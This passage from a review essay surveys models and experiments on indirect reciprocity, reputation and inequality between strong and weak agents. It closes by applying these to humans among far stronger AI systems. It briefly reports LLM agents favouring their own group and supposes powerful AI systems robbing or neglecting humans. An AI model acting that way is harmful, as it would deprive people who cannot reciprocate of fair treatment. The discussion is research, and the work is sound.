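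When choosiness could itself evolve, about half the population became choosy and cooperation averaged 88%. Even when each rejection halved the donor's chance of getting to act, 43% of individuals were still choosy and cooperation remained at 80%.

When the simulations made a random 10% of each generation unable to help, whatever their strategy, cooperation under partner choice fell from 96% to 81%. Most of this drop was unavoidable, because cooperation could not exceed 90% with a tenth of people unable to help. Those who could help did so about 90% of the time.

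The paper gives no separate figures for the people who could not help, but the rule for choosing recipients implies that they received very little. Someone who cannot help starts at zero, drops to −1 at her first turn as donor and never reaches +1. A choosy donor passes her over whenever anyone with a positive score is available. If four fifths of the group have positive scores, a donor who considers five candidates will fail to find one with a positive score less than once in 3,000 searches. But with random pairing, she could still get help from unconditional helpers.

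This kind of choice also means that excusing people who are unable to help is not always enough to protect them. A newcomer who can't help stays at zero if observers leave her score unchanged, and donors looking for a positive score will still pass her over. She gets help only if observers credit her as if she had helped, or if she meets donors who are willing to help people with low scores.

### When everyone can see who is strong

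Helping works as a display of ability only if the audience is unsure how able the helper is. Gintis and colleagues define quality as something "difficult for others to assess directly". Extreme inequality may remove that difficulty, since people can know that a billionaire is rich without seeing her give money away.

Suppose part of the audience already knows how strong a donor is. Her help can impress only the rest, so she benefits overall if v, multiplied by the share who do not yet know, exceeds what she loses by helping. With v = 0.5 and a loss of 0.1, she stops benefiting once 80% of the audience knows. If she becomes so strong that she loses only 0.01 by helping, the limit rises to 98%. If everybody knows, she gains nothing from displaying her ability, so any loss leaves her worse off.

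Strong individuals may still be unsure how they compare with one another, which could keep them competing, but through different kinds of acts. Two millionaires cannot settle which of them is richer by buying a stranger a meal, because both can easily afford it. In Gintis and colleagues' model, the display is honest only when the share of strong people lies between two limits. The upper limit is c_L/c_H times the lower, where c_L and c_H are the display's costs to weaker and stronger individuals. If the slightly weaker rival's cost is only 10% higher, the upper limit is only 10% above the lower. Rivals then need acts that strain them, and meeting the basic needs of the weak may be too easy to show which of them is stronger.

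A helper's intentions can remain hidden even when their ability is obvious. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) treats help as a sign of the helper's stake in the recipient, meaning how much the recipient's welfare matters to the helper. In its model, one person can give up c so that another gains b. The recipient then decides whether to trust the helper, who can honor that trust or betray it.

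Suppose, for illustration, that repaid trust brings each person 1, that betrayal brings the helper 1.5 while the recipient loses 1, and that without trust both get nothing. A helper who is indifferent to the recipient would betray the trust and gain 1.5, so she won't accept a cost above 1.5 to win it. A helper who values the recipient's gains at 0.8 of her own gets 1.8 from repaid trust. If the benefit of the help to the recipient, b, is 4, she also values the help itself at 3.2, so she is willing to accept a cost of up to 5. Help that costs between 1.5 and 5 therefore reveals which kind of helper she is. Barclay and colleagues find that honest signals need not benefit the recipient, and here a worthless gift would also reveal the helper's kind, but only if it cost between 1.5 and 1.8.

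Strong donors have a harder time proving their goodwill because helping takes so little from them. The skilled mechanic gives up only 0.1 to make a repair, and an indifferent mechanic would gladly give up that much for a chance to gain 1.5. To be convincing, a strong donor has to give enough for it to be a sacrifice. In Jones's model with τ = 1/2, a donor with 19 times the capacity of another must give 4.4 times as much to make the same sacrifice. These larger gifts would benefit the weak, at least until they had more than they could use.

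Barclay and colleagues describe a community that seems to judge gifts this way, the Martu, who are Aboriginal hunters of Australia's Western Desert. Better hunters give away a much higher proportion of their catch than worse ones and often take home only a small part of it. Women earn a reputation for generosity by sharing a larger proportion, not just a larger amount, and this gives them better access to hunting partners.

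However, a stake is specific to one relationship. A strong person who helps a weak one shows that she values that person, whose trust may be worth little to her. An able onlooker whose trust is worth more would have to infer from this that she values him too, and the model does not include that inference.

Help for the powerless can look sincere and still serve to attract partners whom the helper later exploits. Johnstone and Bshary model cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer to bite off the clients' mucus and tissue. Many clients cannot retaliate, but they can avoid a cleaner they have just seen bite another fish. Each cleaner switches between a state in which it benefits greatly from biting and one in which it benefits little. In one equilibrium, cleaners help when the benefit of biting is small, which attracts clients, and bite when it is large.

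Suppose cleaners switch state with probability 0.2 per round, clients notice every bite, and a bite harms a client as much as a cleaning benefits it. Clients then do best to approach any cleaner they haven't just seen bite. Although 38% of these visits end in a bite, the average visit still brings a client about a quarter of the value of a cleaning. Cleaners benefit from helping first and biting later only if the larger gain from biting exceeds nine times the smaller gain plus 16 times the cost of cleaning.

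Johnstone and Bshary describe this as helping in order to gain the opportunity to harm. A cleaner's good behaviour shows that it had little to gain from biting a moment ago, which is useful to a client only if cleaners don't change state too quickly. Clients have some power over cleaners, because a cleaner that nobody visits can neither clean nor bite. The weak would have no such power over a strong individual who gained nothing from their company.

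## Unequal groups and discrimination between them

Strength and weakness often correlate with group membership, as in rich and poor districts. Observers can then turn against a whole group, and a weak person may lose help because of her group, even if her own record is good.

### Two groups that fail at different rates

Martinez-Vaquero models this with a very large population in which a share y belongs to group A and the rest to group B. Members of both groups meet at random, everyone sees every act, and everyone uses the same rule from the leading eight. Helping has the same cost c and benefit b for all. The groups differ only in their capacity to help, which falls to zero more often for the poor. A member of A who intends to help lacks the means and fails with probability e_A, and a member of B with probability e_B.

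If e is the average failure rate, total income is proportional to 1 − e. Martinez-Vaquero measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two groups is A's share of income minus its share of the population:

G = y(1 − y)(e_B − e_A) / (1 − e).

If the groups are equally large and fail 30% and 90% of the time, the richer group has 87.5% of the income and 50% of the people, so G is 0.375.

Tolerant people ignore group membership. Intolerant people never help outsiders and always think badly of them. They also think well of members of their own group who refuse to help outsiders, and badly of members who do help. They apply the ordinary rule when both donor and recipient belong to their own group.

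To test whether an attitude can spread, Martinez-Vaquero introduces a few people with the opposite attitude into one group and compares their payoff with the other members' payoff. He sets b at twice c throughout. The test shows whether an invasion can begin, but not how the population ends up.

### When intolerance can spread

Martinez-Vaquero solves the model numerically, mostly for L2 and L4. For simple standing (L3), his payoff formulas reduce to a condition that the paper does not give. Group A stays tolerant if

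b(1 − e) > c(1 − y e_A).

The left side is the value of a good reputation, given that the average donor succeeds with probability 1 − e. The right side is what a person saves by becoming intolerant. She stops helping outsiders, but she starts helping some members of her own group whom everyone else refuses to help. Others refuse them because they failed to help an outsider, and she helps them because she approves of that failure. The more often her group fails, the more such members there are, and the less she saves.

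Suppose two groups are equally large, with b = 2 and c = 1. If everyone fails 60% of the time, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.7, so both groups stay tolerant. If instead the rich fail 30% of the time and the poor 90%, the average is still 60% and the left side is still 0.8. But the right side falls to 0.55 for the poor and rises to 0.85 for the rich, so intolerance can spread among the rich.

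This agrees with Martinez-Vaquero's main finding, that inequality lets intolerance invade populations that would resist it if they were equal. It fits less well with his remark that intolerance breaks out more easily in disfavoured minorities. A minority is more susceptible because y e_A is small when y is small, but under simple standing, poverty within the group does not add to this. For a very small minority, the formulas give b(1 − e_B) > c under any of the rules L1 to L6, so the minority's own failure rate has no effect and only the majority's ability to repay help matters.

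Martinez-Vaquero finds that intolerance in one group almost inevitably spreads to the other, especially if the first group is the majority. Relations can also worsen even while the other group remains tolerant. If a rich minority becomes intolerant, a poor and tolerant majority helps it less because the minority's refusals to help give it a bad reputation.

Once both groups are intolerant, no change in the failure rates brings tolerance back under L1 to L6. A tolerant person who helps outsiders gets nothing from them in return, and her own group thinks badly of her for it.

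### The rules that resist intolerance

Under L7 and L8, by contrast, intolerant newcomers could never invade a fully tolerant population in an earlier version of the model, where both groups fail equally often (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2014, *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress*). Tolerant newcomers could sometimes even invade a minority in a fully intolerant population. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta attribute this to the rules' strictness, since a person with a bad reputation can recover only by helping someone with a good one.

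The 2023 paper relies on this earlier result, although the earlier model had no inequality between groups. For L7, at least, the payoff formulas give the same result when the groups are unequal. A tolerant member of group A earns (b − c)(1 − e)(1 − e_A) per turn as donor and recipient, and an intolerant newcomer earns less whenever b exceeds c.

Although L7 keeps the rich from discriminating against the poor as a group, it leaves the poor about as badly off as discrimination would. Under L7, the share of a group in good repute equals the share of its members' attempts to help that succeed. In the example with failure rates of 30% for the rich and 90% for the poor, only 10% of the poor are in good repute, and others meet 4% of their needs. Under simple standing, others would meet 17.5% of their needs as long as everyone stayed tolerant. If the rich then became intolerant, that figure could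 be at most 5%, because only other poor people would still help, and they succeed one time in ten.

### Redistribution and subsidies

Redistribution in the model raises one group's failure rate and lowers the other's without changing the average. The condition for simple standing shows when this can prevent intolerance. The table is for two groups of equal size, with b = 2c.

| Average failure rate | Failure rates at which both groups stay tolerant |
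|---|---|
| 45% | Any |
| 55% | Both between 20% and 90% |
| 60% | Both between 40% and 80% |
| 65% | Both between 60% and 70% |
| 70% | None |

Inequality therefore matters only when the average is between 50% and about 67%. Helping outsiders remains worthwhile below that range however unequal the groups are, and no redistribution can protect tolerance above it. Martinez-Vaquero concludes that inequality can promote intolerance even more than overall poverty does, but under simple standing it does so only in a population that is already poor.

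Martinez-Vaquero's own maps, for L2 and L4, distinguish between early and late redistribution. Early redistribution moves a tolerant population into the safe range before anyone exploits the inequality. Late redistribution can work only for some failure rates, and only while one group is still tolerant. A government may first have to shift wealth towards the intolerant minority until tolerance can spread there again, and then shift some of it back to reach the safe range. Few governments would find it easy to reward the intolerant group first. The model also assumes that redistribution costs nothing, so he treats his results as the best case.

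Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta instead consider a subsidy, in which an outside body pays part or all of the cost of helping members of the other group. Even a full subsidy to one group in a fully intolerant population can make only that group tolerant. Subsidising both groups can restore full tolerance, but intolerance can invade again as soon as the payments stop, unless people have meanwhile become better able to help.

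### Why the poor may favour the rich who shun them

In one of Martinez-Vaquero's results, the poor seem to help the rich at their own expense. The rich make up 70% of the population, the Gini coefficient is 0.3 and the average failure rate is 30%. The rich are intolerant and the poor are tolerant. Under L4, the poor cooperate about three times as much with the rich as with one another.

These figures refer to intentions. Solving the Gini formula for the two failure rates gives

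e_A = e − (1 − e)G/y and e_B = e + (1 − e)G/(1 − y).

With y = 0.7, G = 0.3 and e = 0.3, e_A is 0 and e_B is 1, so the rich always succeed when they try to help and the poor never do. The threefold difference therefore describes whom the poor minority would help if they could.

The intentions follow from the recipients' reputations. By the paper's equations for L4, poor observers think well of about 91% of the rich and 28% of the poor, a ratio of 3.3. In most of their encounters the rich help one another, which poor observers count in their favour. When the rich choose not to help a poor person, these observers usually consider the refusal justified, because 72% of the poor are in bad repute. But a poor person who is unable to help a rich one usually loses her good reputation, because the rich person is usually in good repute.

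The poor are in the same position as the permanently unable minority of 30% considered earlier, except that the able now shun them. When the able were tolerant, others met 16% of the needs of the unable. Now nobody meets any of the needs of the poor, because the rich refuse to help and the poor have nothing to give. Under L4, with b twice c, a tolerant rich majority would have resisted a few intolerant newcomers, so it must have become intolerant in some other way.

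Under L2 the preference disappears because every poor person ends up with a bad reputation, and L2 requires donors with a bad reputation to help anybody. The poor therefore always intend to help everyone, rich or poor, but never actually provide any help.

The effect is smaller but persists when the poor can sometimes help. If G is 0.15 and everything else stays the same, the rich fail 15% of the time and the poor 65%. By the same equations, the poor then hold good opinions of 70% of the rich and 57% of one another. Allowing for failures, they help the rich in about 25% of encounters and other poor people in 20%. They still favour the rich, who never help them, but by a quarter rather than threefold.

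### When a good name among neighbours is enough

The intolerant people in this model refuse to help outsiders on principle. Cooperation between groups can also break down without hostility if people care more about their reputation in a small circle than in a large one.

Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, divide a population into k local groups of equal size. Each person can contribute some of her own resources to a local pool, which returns b_l for her group to share, or to a global pool, which returns b_g for everybody to share. She then meets a random member of her own group, who may or may not help her, depending on what she did. The group can therefore reward whichever kind of contribution it values.

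Suppose there are five groups, a contribution costs 1, b_l is 2 and b_g is 3. If everyone contributes to the global pool, each person has a net gain of 2. If one group switches to its local pool, its members receive 2 from that pool and 2.4 from the other groups' global contributions, for a net gain of 3.4. The net gain for members of the other four groups falls to 1.4. Once all five groups have switched, everyone has a net gain of 1, half of what they had at the start.

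A whole group gains by switching if b_l > b_g/k. The paper prints this inequality reversed, but its explanation and its more general condition both require this version. With five groups, the global pool would have to return more than five times as much as a local one to prevent the switch, and the required ratio rises with the number of groups.

Reputation sustains whichever custom prevails in a group. If neighbours help only those who contribute globally, one person who switches to contributing locally loses their help, but if enough neighbours switch together, they can help one another instead. When help between neighbours gives the recipient 3, takes 1 from the helper and goes wrong 5% of the time, local contributors must make up about 58% of their group before switching benefits them.

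Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, object that the result depends on people receiving help only from their own group. In their experiment, participants often met members of other groups at the second stage. Participants helped outsiders about as readily as insiders, and they rewarded outsiders more for contributing globally than for contributing only to their own group. In *Reply to Gross et al* (2024), Schnell and Muthukrishna agree that frequent contact across groups makes global cooperation more stable, but they doubt that such contact is realistic, since people mostly deal with those they live and work among.

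Everyone in Schnell and Muthukrishna's model has the same capacity, so any conclusion about the strong and the weak is an inference. If one of the five groups were ten times as productive as the others in both pools, it would switch under the same condition, because both sides of b_l > b_g/k would grow tenfold. But its switch would make each person in the other groups lose 6 instead of 0.6. If the strong can get the help they need from one another, they would split off for the same reason equal groups do, and the weak would lose far more than members of equal groups.

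### When people judge by group instead of record

Observers may judge all members of a group alike even without hostility towards it, because keeping track of individuals takes effort. In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012), Masuda modelled people who know the records of their own group's members but judge outsiders by their group's reputation. Depending on the norm, the stable outcome is cooperation with everyone, partial favouritism or help for insiders only.

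*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when people can choose to stereotype. An observer watches one random member of a group, judges that person and applies the verdict to all members. Donors use this verdict with probability p and otherwise look up the recipient's individual record, which may reduce their payoff. The two groups are equal in size and ability.

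Stereotyping can raise cooperation if everyone shares the same stereotypes but people disagree about individuals, because disagreement is itself a cause of refusals. However, it weakens the reason to help. One person's conduct has almost no effect on the reputation of a large group, so helping is rewarded only by donors who look at her own record. Mistakes aside, helping is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)b > c.

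Kawakatsu and colleagues use b = 3 and c = 1, which puts the limit at p = 2/3. Their own analysis, which includes a 2% rate for each kind of mistake, is consistent with this limit. At p = 0.67, discriminators can no longer persist, and universal refusal is the only stable outcome.

People may nevertheless exceed this limit. If the cost of consulting individual records is high enough, people who stereotype do better than those who don't, and they become common. People who always refuse to help can then invade. Stereotyping is also hard to reverse. In one case with fully public reputations, as the cost of consulting a record falls, people keep relying on stereotypes at least 85% of the time until that cost reaches about a third of the cost of helping, when they stop altogether.

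Frequent failures to help also encourage stereotyping in this model, because they make individual records less informative. If that holds for unequal groups, which Kawakatsu and colleagues do not test, poverty would make people more likely to judge by group. The effect on the weak would depend on how many others in their group can help. In a group where three members in ten can never help, a random observation could give the whole group, including those three, a good reputation up to 70% of the time. In a group where nobody can help, an observer would see only refusals. An able person who joined such a group would share its bad reputation and have little reason to help.

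Stereotypes can be based on a person's strategy instead of a visible label. In *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) model people who expect good conduct from anyone who behaves as the majority does. As reliance on this expectation grows from zero to complete, the number of stable cooperative combinations of rule and behaviour rises from 25 to 60, including all of the original 25. However, only rare newcomers stereotype in the model, while the majority continues to use individual records. Wei and colleagues also warn that stereotypes can do harm when they rest on categories that people cannot control.

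Their model also assumes equal capacity, but two of its features could matter to people who are unable to help. Someone who would help if she could has the same strategy as the majority, so a newcomer who judged her by that strategy would overlook her bad record. But he would have to know that she was willing, and he could not learn that from her refusals. The second feature is that eight of the new combinations use the same assessment rules as the leading eight and achieve almost as much cooperation. Under six of these, donors in bad repute help recipients in bad repute, so people who can never help would get a little help, as they do under L1 and L2.

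The models do not show which kind of information people use when a person's record conflicts with her group's. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested this question on AI agents built from language models. Each agent saw a history in which both groups favoured their own members, but one insider had been stingy towards it and one outsider generous. It then divided ten points among itself and these two. With group labels hidden, agents built on 11 of 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while those built on the four smallest favoured the stingy insider. Showing the labels moved some mid-sized models back towards favouring their own group.

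Chen also gave three groups unequal wealth, with starting balances of about 105, 55 and 5 points. Before the agents had any shared history, agents built on most of the models gave more to the poorer of two strangers. Afterwards, the recipient's wealth made almost no difference, and agents mostly followed the favouritism they had seen. Poor agents favoured their own group much more than rich ones did. With GPT-4.1, for example, the gap between insiders and outsiders was 5.5 points for the poor and 1.2 for the rich. The poor group also gained more wealth than the rich group with 11 of the 15 models. But every agent had the same ten points to give in each round, so the poor could help one another as much as the rich could, unlike the poor in Martinez-Vaquero's model.

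## What experiments with rich and poor players show

Observers can judge a gift by its size, by how much the giver sacrificed, or by how much the recipient needed it. In the models, observers who follow the leading eight rules use none of these criteria, while observers in Jones's model use size and sometimes sacrifice. Experiments with rich and poor players show which criteria people actually use.

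### Large gifts and large sacrifices

Hackel and Zaki (2018), in *Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation*, tested whether people reward the rich more than the poor for equal generosity. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality* describes the design. Some online participants received 200 points and others 60, by chance. Each repeatedly chose to share either 20% or 50% with a future participant, so a rich giver who shared 20% gave more points (40) than a poor giver who shared 50% (30). Recipients then chose which givers to deal with over a series of rounds, and each time they saw how much the giver had and shared.

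Afterwards, recipients unexpectedly got the chance to give points back. They had the same number of points for each giver, so they had no strategic reason to favour the rich. They returned more to people who usually shared half, but also more to rich givers than to equally generous poor ones.

That is direct reciprocity, so to study reputation, Hackel and Zaki ran a second experiment in which recipients rated the givers from one to five stars for the benefit of future investors. The rich again did better at the same level of generosity. Among givers who never shared half, the rich averaged 0.8 stars more than the poor. Investors chose the highest-rated giver 93% of the time, so even a small bias in the ratings could greatly affect who received investment.

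Hackel and Zaki explain this as reward learning, in which people come to like whoever has brought them gains. Participants who paid more attention to the points they received than to the giver's generosity favoured the rich most. All participants could see how much each giver had, so the results count against the assumption that observers who know the cost of a gift will give the poor full credit for it. They fit better with norms that base reputation on the amount given. The recipients did not differ in need, however, so the experiment doesn't test whether people earn extra credit for helping the weak.

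Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, in *Invisible Inequality Leads to Punishing the Poor and Rewarding the Rich*, found much more sympathy for poor givers. In their first experiment, 315 Americans each chose one of five charity donors to receive a $1 bonus. The richest donor had an income between $100,000 and $200,000 and gave $4,130, at most 4.1% of that income. The poorest had an income below $25,000 and gave $1,874, at least 7.5%. Participants who saw only the donations tended to reward the richest donor, while those who also saw the incomes tended to reward the poorest.

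The second experiment used a public goods game with 600 participants in groups of five. In every round, the five players received 55, 19, 13, 9 and 4 units, a split chosen to match the American income distribution. The game doubled their contributions and divided the total equally among them. Players could then pay to reward or punish one another. On average, the richest gave 20.5 units, or 37% of their income, and the poorest gave 2.8 units, or 71% of theirs.

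Players rewarded the rich and punished the poor when they could not see incomes, and did the reverse when they could. A third experiment with 440 participants gave the highest incomes to those who performed best in a task, and the pattern was the same. All of these players knew that the incomes followed the American distribution, but they still punished the poor unless they could see each person's income.

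In the fourth experiment, 313 participants decided which of five New York school districts should pay an extra tax, after seeing how much parents in each had donated to their schools.

| Outcome | Incomes hidden | Incomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Final Gini coefficient, random incomes | 0.238 | 0.169 |
| Final Gini coefficient, earned incomes | 0.255 | 0.124 |
| Participants who would tax the poorest district | 41.5% | 7.1% |
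| Participants who would tax the richest district | 4.4% | 77.3% |

Sacrifice alone cannot explain the tax decisions. Parents in the poorest district gave an average of $353, about 1.0% of the median income there and the smallest share of all five districts. Those in the richest gave $1,486, or 2.0%. Yet few people wanted to tax the poorest district once they knew its income. They seem to have considered who could afford to pay. In the second experiment, too, players who saw incomes punished the richest member more than anyone else, even when that person had contributed the same percentage as others.

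The two research teams may have reached different results because their participants had different relationships with the people they judged. Hackel and Zaki's recipients had dealt with the same givers often enough to grow fond of the rich ones. In the public goods games, players' labels changed every round, so nobody could form a lasting attachment. In the bonus and tax experiments, participants had received nothing from the people they judged. If this explanation is right, bystanders may judge the poor more fairly than recipients do.

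The results of Hauser and colleagues support the idea that observers will excuse small contributions if they can see a person's means. They also suggest that making means visible helps keep the rich contributing. In the second experiment, the richest players' contributions fell over the ten rounds when incomes were hidden but held steady when they were visible. However, rewarding the poor most would give the rich a reason to pose as poor if they could, which Jones's stability conditions rule out. The experiments also set the same limit on everyone's spending on rewards and punishments, whereas rich people outside the laboratory can usually spend more on both.

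### Whether reputation widens the gap

Reputation may not increase inequality overall, even if people's judgements of the rich are biased. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021) measures both how far apart people's final earnings are and how closely those earnings follow their conduct. Tsvetkova first simulated networks of 100 individuals, in which some always cooperated, some never did, and the rest responded to their partners. Reputation narrowed the differences in earnings when partners changed at random. When individuals could choose their partners, reputation could widen those differences if many individuals never cooperated, because others then isolated the non-cooperators completely.

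Tsvetkova then reanalysed nine experiments on networks of at least ten people, comparing groups that had information about past conduct with groups that did not. Where partners changed at random, information reduced the spread of earnings in seven of eight comparisons, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. Where people chose their partners, information increased the spread in 10 of 23 comparisons, with no clear tendency either way. After she excluded eight of these 23 in which almost everyone cooperated, information strengthened the link between conduct and earnings in 12 of the remaining 15. These tests use only the direction of each difference, not its size.

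Players in these experiments did not start with unequal wealth, so the results are compatible with those of Hackel and Zaki. Reputation can reward good conduct among equals but still favour the rich when wealth is unequal. Tsvetkova points out that matching rewards to conduct means less when people can cooperate only because of an arbitrary advantage. People who can never help would look just like her simulated individuals who never cooperate, and others would probably isolate them too, as in the simulations of partner choice.

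In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (2022), Melamed, Simpson and colleagues varied wealth directly. They placed 1,080 people in 40 networks, where each person started with about four partners. In each of 19 rounds, participants gave the same amount, from 0 to 50 units, to each of their partners. Every three rounds, they could drop one partner and propose a link to someone new.

Melamed and colleagues started everyone in some networks with 1,000 units, while in others starting wealth had a Gini coefficient of 0.3, similar to that of Austria or Poland. They also varied what a gift was worth. In ordinary networks, the recipient got twice what the giver paid. In the others, a gift was worth more if the giver was richer, so a rich partner who cooperated was especially valuable.

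When their partners were richer, people gave slightly less in the ordinary networks but slightly more if rich partners' gifts were worth more. The difference was about one unit for each step up the wealth scale, while average gifts exceeded 40 units. Participants had to give every partner the same amount, so they could not single out the rich ones.

Wealth had a clearer effect on the choice of new partners. Each step up the wealth scale multiplied a person's odds of being chosen by about 1.33 in the ordinary networks and by 1.79 in networks where rich partners' gifts were worth more. Over the experiment, 15.5% of participants lost all their partners. This risk was greatest in networks where starting wealth was unequal and rich partners' gifts were worth more, even though the people isolated there had cooperated more than those isolated elsewhere.

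The evidence that this made wealth more unequal is weaker. Making rich partners more valuable raised the final Gini coefficient by 0.016 (p = 0.08). But the findings on partner choice support the prediction of Roberts and colleagues that able people end up with one another. They also show that people who cooperate may still be left out.

Visible wealth can harm the poor as well as help them. *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks* (Nishi, Shirado and colleagues, 2015) found that making wealth visible reduced cooperation, the number of connections between people and total wealth, while high initial inequality alone did little harm. Hauser and colleagues suggest that it matters whether people can reward and punish each other. If people can see who is rich but can only choose their partners, the rich and poor may separate.

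### Reputations in four Colombian communities

In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Most lived in poverty and knew their neighbours well, whereas people in laboratory games usually know only what the researchers show them about one another. Participants marked photographs of the people they considered especially generous or selfish. They then played three games with real money, in which they could give coins to others, take coins from others, or pay 1,000 pesos to make someone lose 4,000. Nobody learned who had given to them, taken from them or punished them.

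The table shows how people's reputations across the whole community correlated with how others treated them, after Redhead and colleagues accounted for the relationships between individual pairs.

| Reputation and treatment | Lowland | Coastal | Highland | Altiplano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, and received coins | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Generous, and lost coins to takers | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
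| Selfish, and suffered punishment | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Selfish, and lost coins to takers | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.36 | −0.16 |

People with generous reputations received more and lost less in all four communities. In three, people punished those with selfish reputations, while in the highland community punishment was too rare for a reliable estimate. The highland community was also the only one where people who took from others clearly targeted those with selfish reputations.

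Unexpectedly, people whom many neighbours considered selfish were slightly more likely than others to receive gifts, as well as punishment. Redhead and colleagues suspect that the poorest people look selfish because they can't give enough to earn a generous reputation, and that some neighbours help them anyway because they are in need. Consistent with this, some participants said during the games that they took from wealthy people, especially stingy ones, and spared those most in need.

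If this interpretation is right, the leading eight rules correctly predict that people who are unable to help get a bad reputation, but wrongly predict that others will then refuse to help them. Need would be a separate reason for helping. The gifts were secret, so donors could not have given them to improve their reputation, although they may have been following habits formed in public. Redhead and colleagues did not include wealth in their analysis or manipulate any variables, so the explanation remains untested.

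### Expectations before anyone has acted

The poor may also be at a disadvantage before they have any record. The Max Planck Society's *The Rich, the Poor and Social Cooperation* describes laboratory experiments by the economist Andrea Martinangeli, in which players secretly decided how much of their money to put into a public good. Both rich and poor players believed that the rich would cooperate more. When players had no information to correct these beliefs, their contributions over time rose and fell with what they expected of the rich, but not with what they expected of the poor. In fact, the rich contributed relatively less than the poor, as they did in the public goods games of Hauser and colleagues.

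Under the standing rule, people start with equal reputations, but Martinangeli's players formed expectations of each other from wealth alone, much as people do in the models of stereotyping. These expectations were about contributions, however, and players who expect the poor to give less don't necessarily think they deserve less help.

### Credit for helping someone weaker

Jones's generalized reciprocity depends on the strong receiving credit for helping the weak. The closest evidence comes from workplace research. In three experiments, Inesi, Adams and Gupta (2021), in *When it pays to be kind*, found that observers were more likely to reward employees who were generous to less powerful co-workers than those who were generous to more powerful ones. In two of the experiments, observers paid for the rewards with their own money. The third showed that the difference arose from what observers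 thought of the employee's motives.

People seem to anticipate this credit. In the three studies in *How prosocial actors use power hierarchies to build moral reputation* (Inesi and Rios, 2023), people more often chose to help a less powerful person when their own reputation was at stake. According to London Business School, the studies included more than 1,000 working professionals in total, and the preference was strongest when peers could see the choice. Helping people who will never return the help can bring rewards outside workplaces too. In *Donors to charity gain in both indirect reciprocity and political reputation* (Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck, 2002), group members gave more to those who had donated publicly.

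These findings count against image scoring, but they fit Zahavi's account of why helping the weak impresses onlookers. They only partly support Jones, because his observers infer how much a donor is able to give, whereas these observers were judging her motives. Also, a junior colleague can return favours, unlike someone with no capacity.

In six experiments with 599 American adults, Chen and Saxe (2026), *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, tested what people expect to happen next when the weak cannot repay. In the first, participants read about one person doing something generous for another, such as buying coffee, and rated on a seven-point scale how likely each was to do it next time. When the two had equal power and status, participants thought the recipient was slightly more likely to take a turn (4.75) than the giver was to give again (4.49).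 When the two were unequal, participants thought the giver was much more likely to give again (5.25) than the recipient was to repay (3.48).

Participants' expectations that a giver would repeat the act barely depended on whether the giver ranked higher or lower than the recipient. In a second experiment, the average ratings were 4.87 for higher-ranked givers and 4.86 for lower-ranked ones. So the weak are not expected to repay help from the strong, but once they have helped the strong, they are expected to keep giving. Participants expected slightly less repetition from higher-ranked givers when the act benefited the recipient much more than the giver, which is the kind of help the weak would most like to continue.

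In the last two experiments, participants earned money by coordinating with simulated partners. At the first meeting, they usually offered to give when their rank was equal to or lower than their partner's, but not when it was higher. After a successful first meeting with someone of different rank, they tended to keep the same roles, in one experiment even when giving earned them one point and receiving would have earned two. A precedent may therefore keep higher-ranked people helping only once they have started for some other reason.

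Chen and Saxe's experiments show that people don't apply balanced reciprocity to every relationship, and that an unequal exchange can seem normal to those involved. The experiments studied relationships between two people, so they do not show that third parties would reward the strong for continuing to help the weak.

### When wealth differs more

The wealth gaps in these experiments are modest. Hackel and Zaki's rich givers had 3.3 times as much as the poor ones, and the richest players in the public goods games of Hauser and colleagues had about 14 times as much as the poorest. The experiments therefore don't test the extreme inequality at which, in the models, the strong need almost nothing from anyone. They also don't test how people judge someone who can never help, because every poor player could give something and so show good faith.

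When the wealth gap is moderate, many people care more about a partner's willingness to give than about their wealth. The Conversation's *Does it really pay to be generous?* describes an experiment in which 788 people played a game where some had five times as much money to share as others. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) cite this and similar studies as evidence that some people choose a willing partner over an able one, even when they know the able one would probably bring them more.

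The preference for generous partners over wealthy ones weakens as differences in wealth grow. *People prefer generous partners over wealthy ones, unless wealth is highly unequal* (Hedrih, 2026) reports two experiments by Yuta Kawamura and Pat Barclay. Participants first saw how 20 potential partners had shared money. In one group, the partners all had about $150 but gave away between 3% and 56% of it. In the other, they all gave away about 30% but had between $16 and $280. The amounts they gave were the same in both groups. Participants then chose whether to learn a new partner's wealth or generosity.

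Among the 350 people in the first experiment, 82% asked about generosity when generosity varied, but only 55% did when wealth varied. In the second, with 600 people, the figures were 90% and 61%. A third group, which saw no past behaviour, asked about generosity 87% of the time. People therefore seem to start with an interest in generosity and switch to wealth when they see that it varies widely.

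The choices were hypothetical, and the richest partner had only 17.5 times as much as the poorest. But if people's attention keeps shifting this way as inequality grows, being generous would do less to help poor people get chosen as partners. The strong would also gain less from showing generosity, because more people would look first at what a potential partner owns.

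## What the models imply for humans among far stronger AI systems

If AI systems become far more capable than people, humans may have almost nothing to offer them in return for help. One hope is that powerful AI systems would still treat humans well, because one that robbed or neglected humans would get a bad reputation among other powerful systems and lose their help. Humans would then be low-capacity recipients, and their safety would depend on whether strong agents reward one another for helping such recipients.

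### Who has made the argument, and who relies on trade instead

The statistician I. J. Good reportedly proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule" in the 1960s: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. It is hard to see what you gain by following it, because your inferiors can't reward you and your superiors may not know or care how you treat anyone weaker. Reputation would make following the rule worthwhile if superiors helped only those who had been good to their own inferiors.

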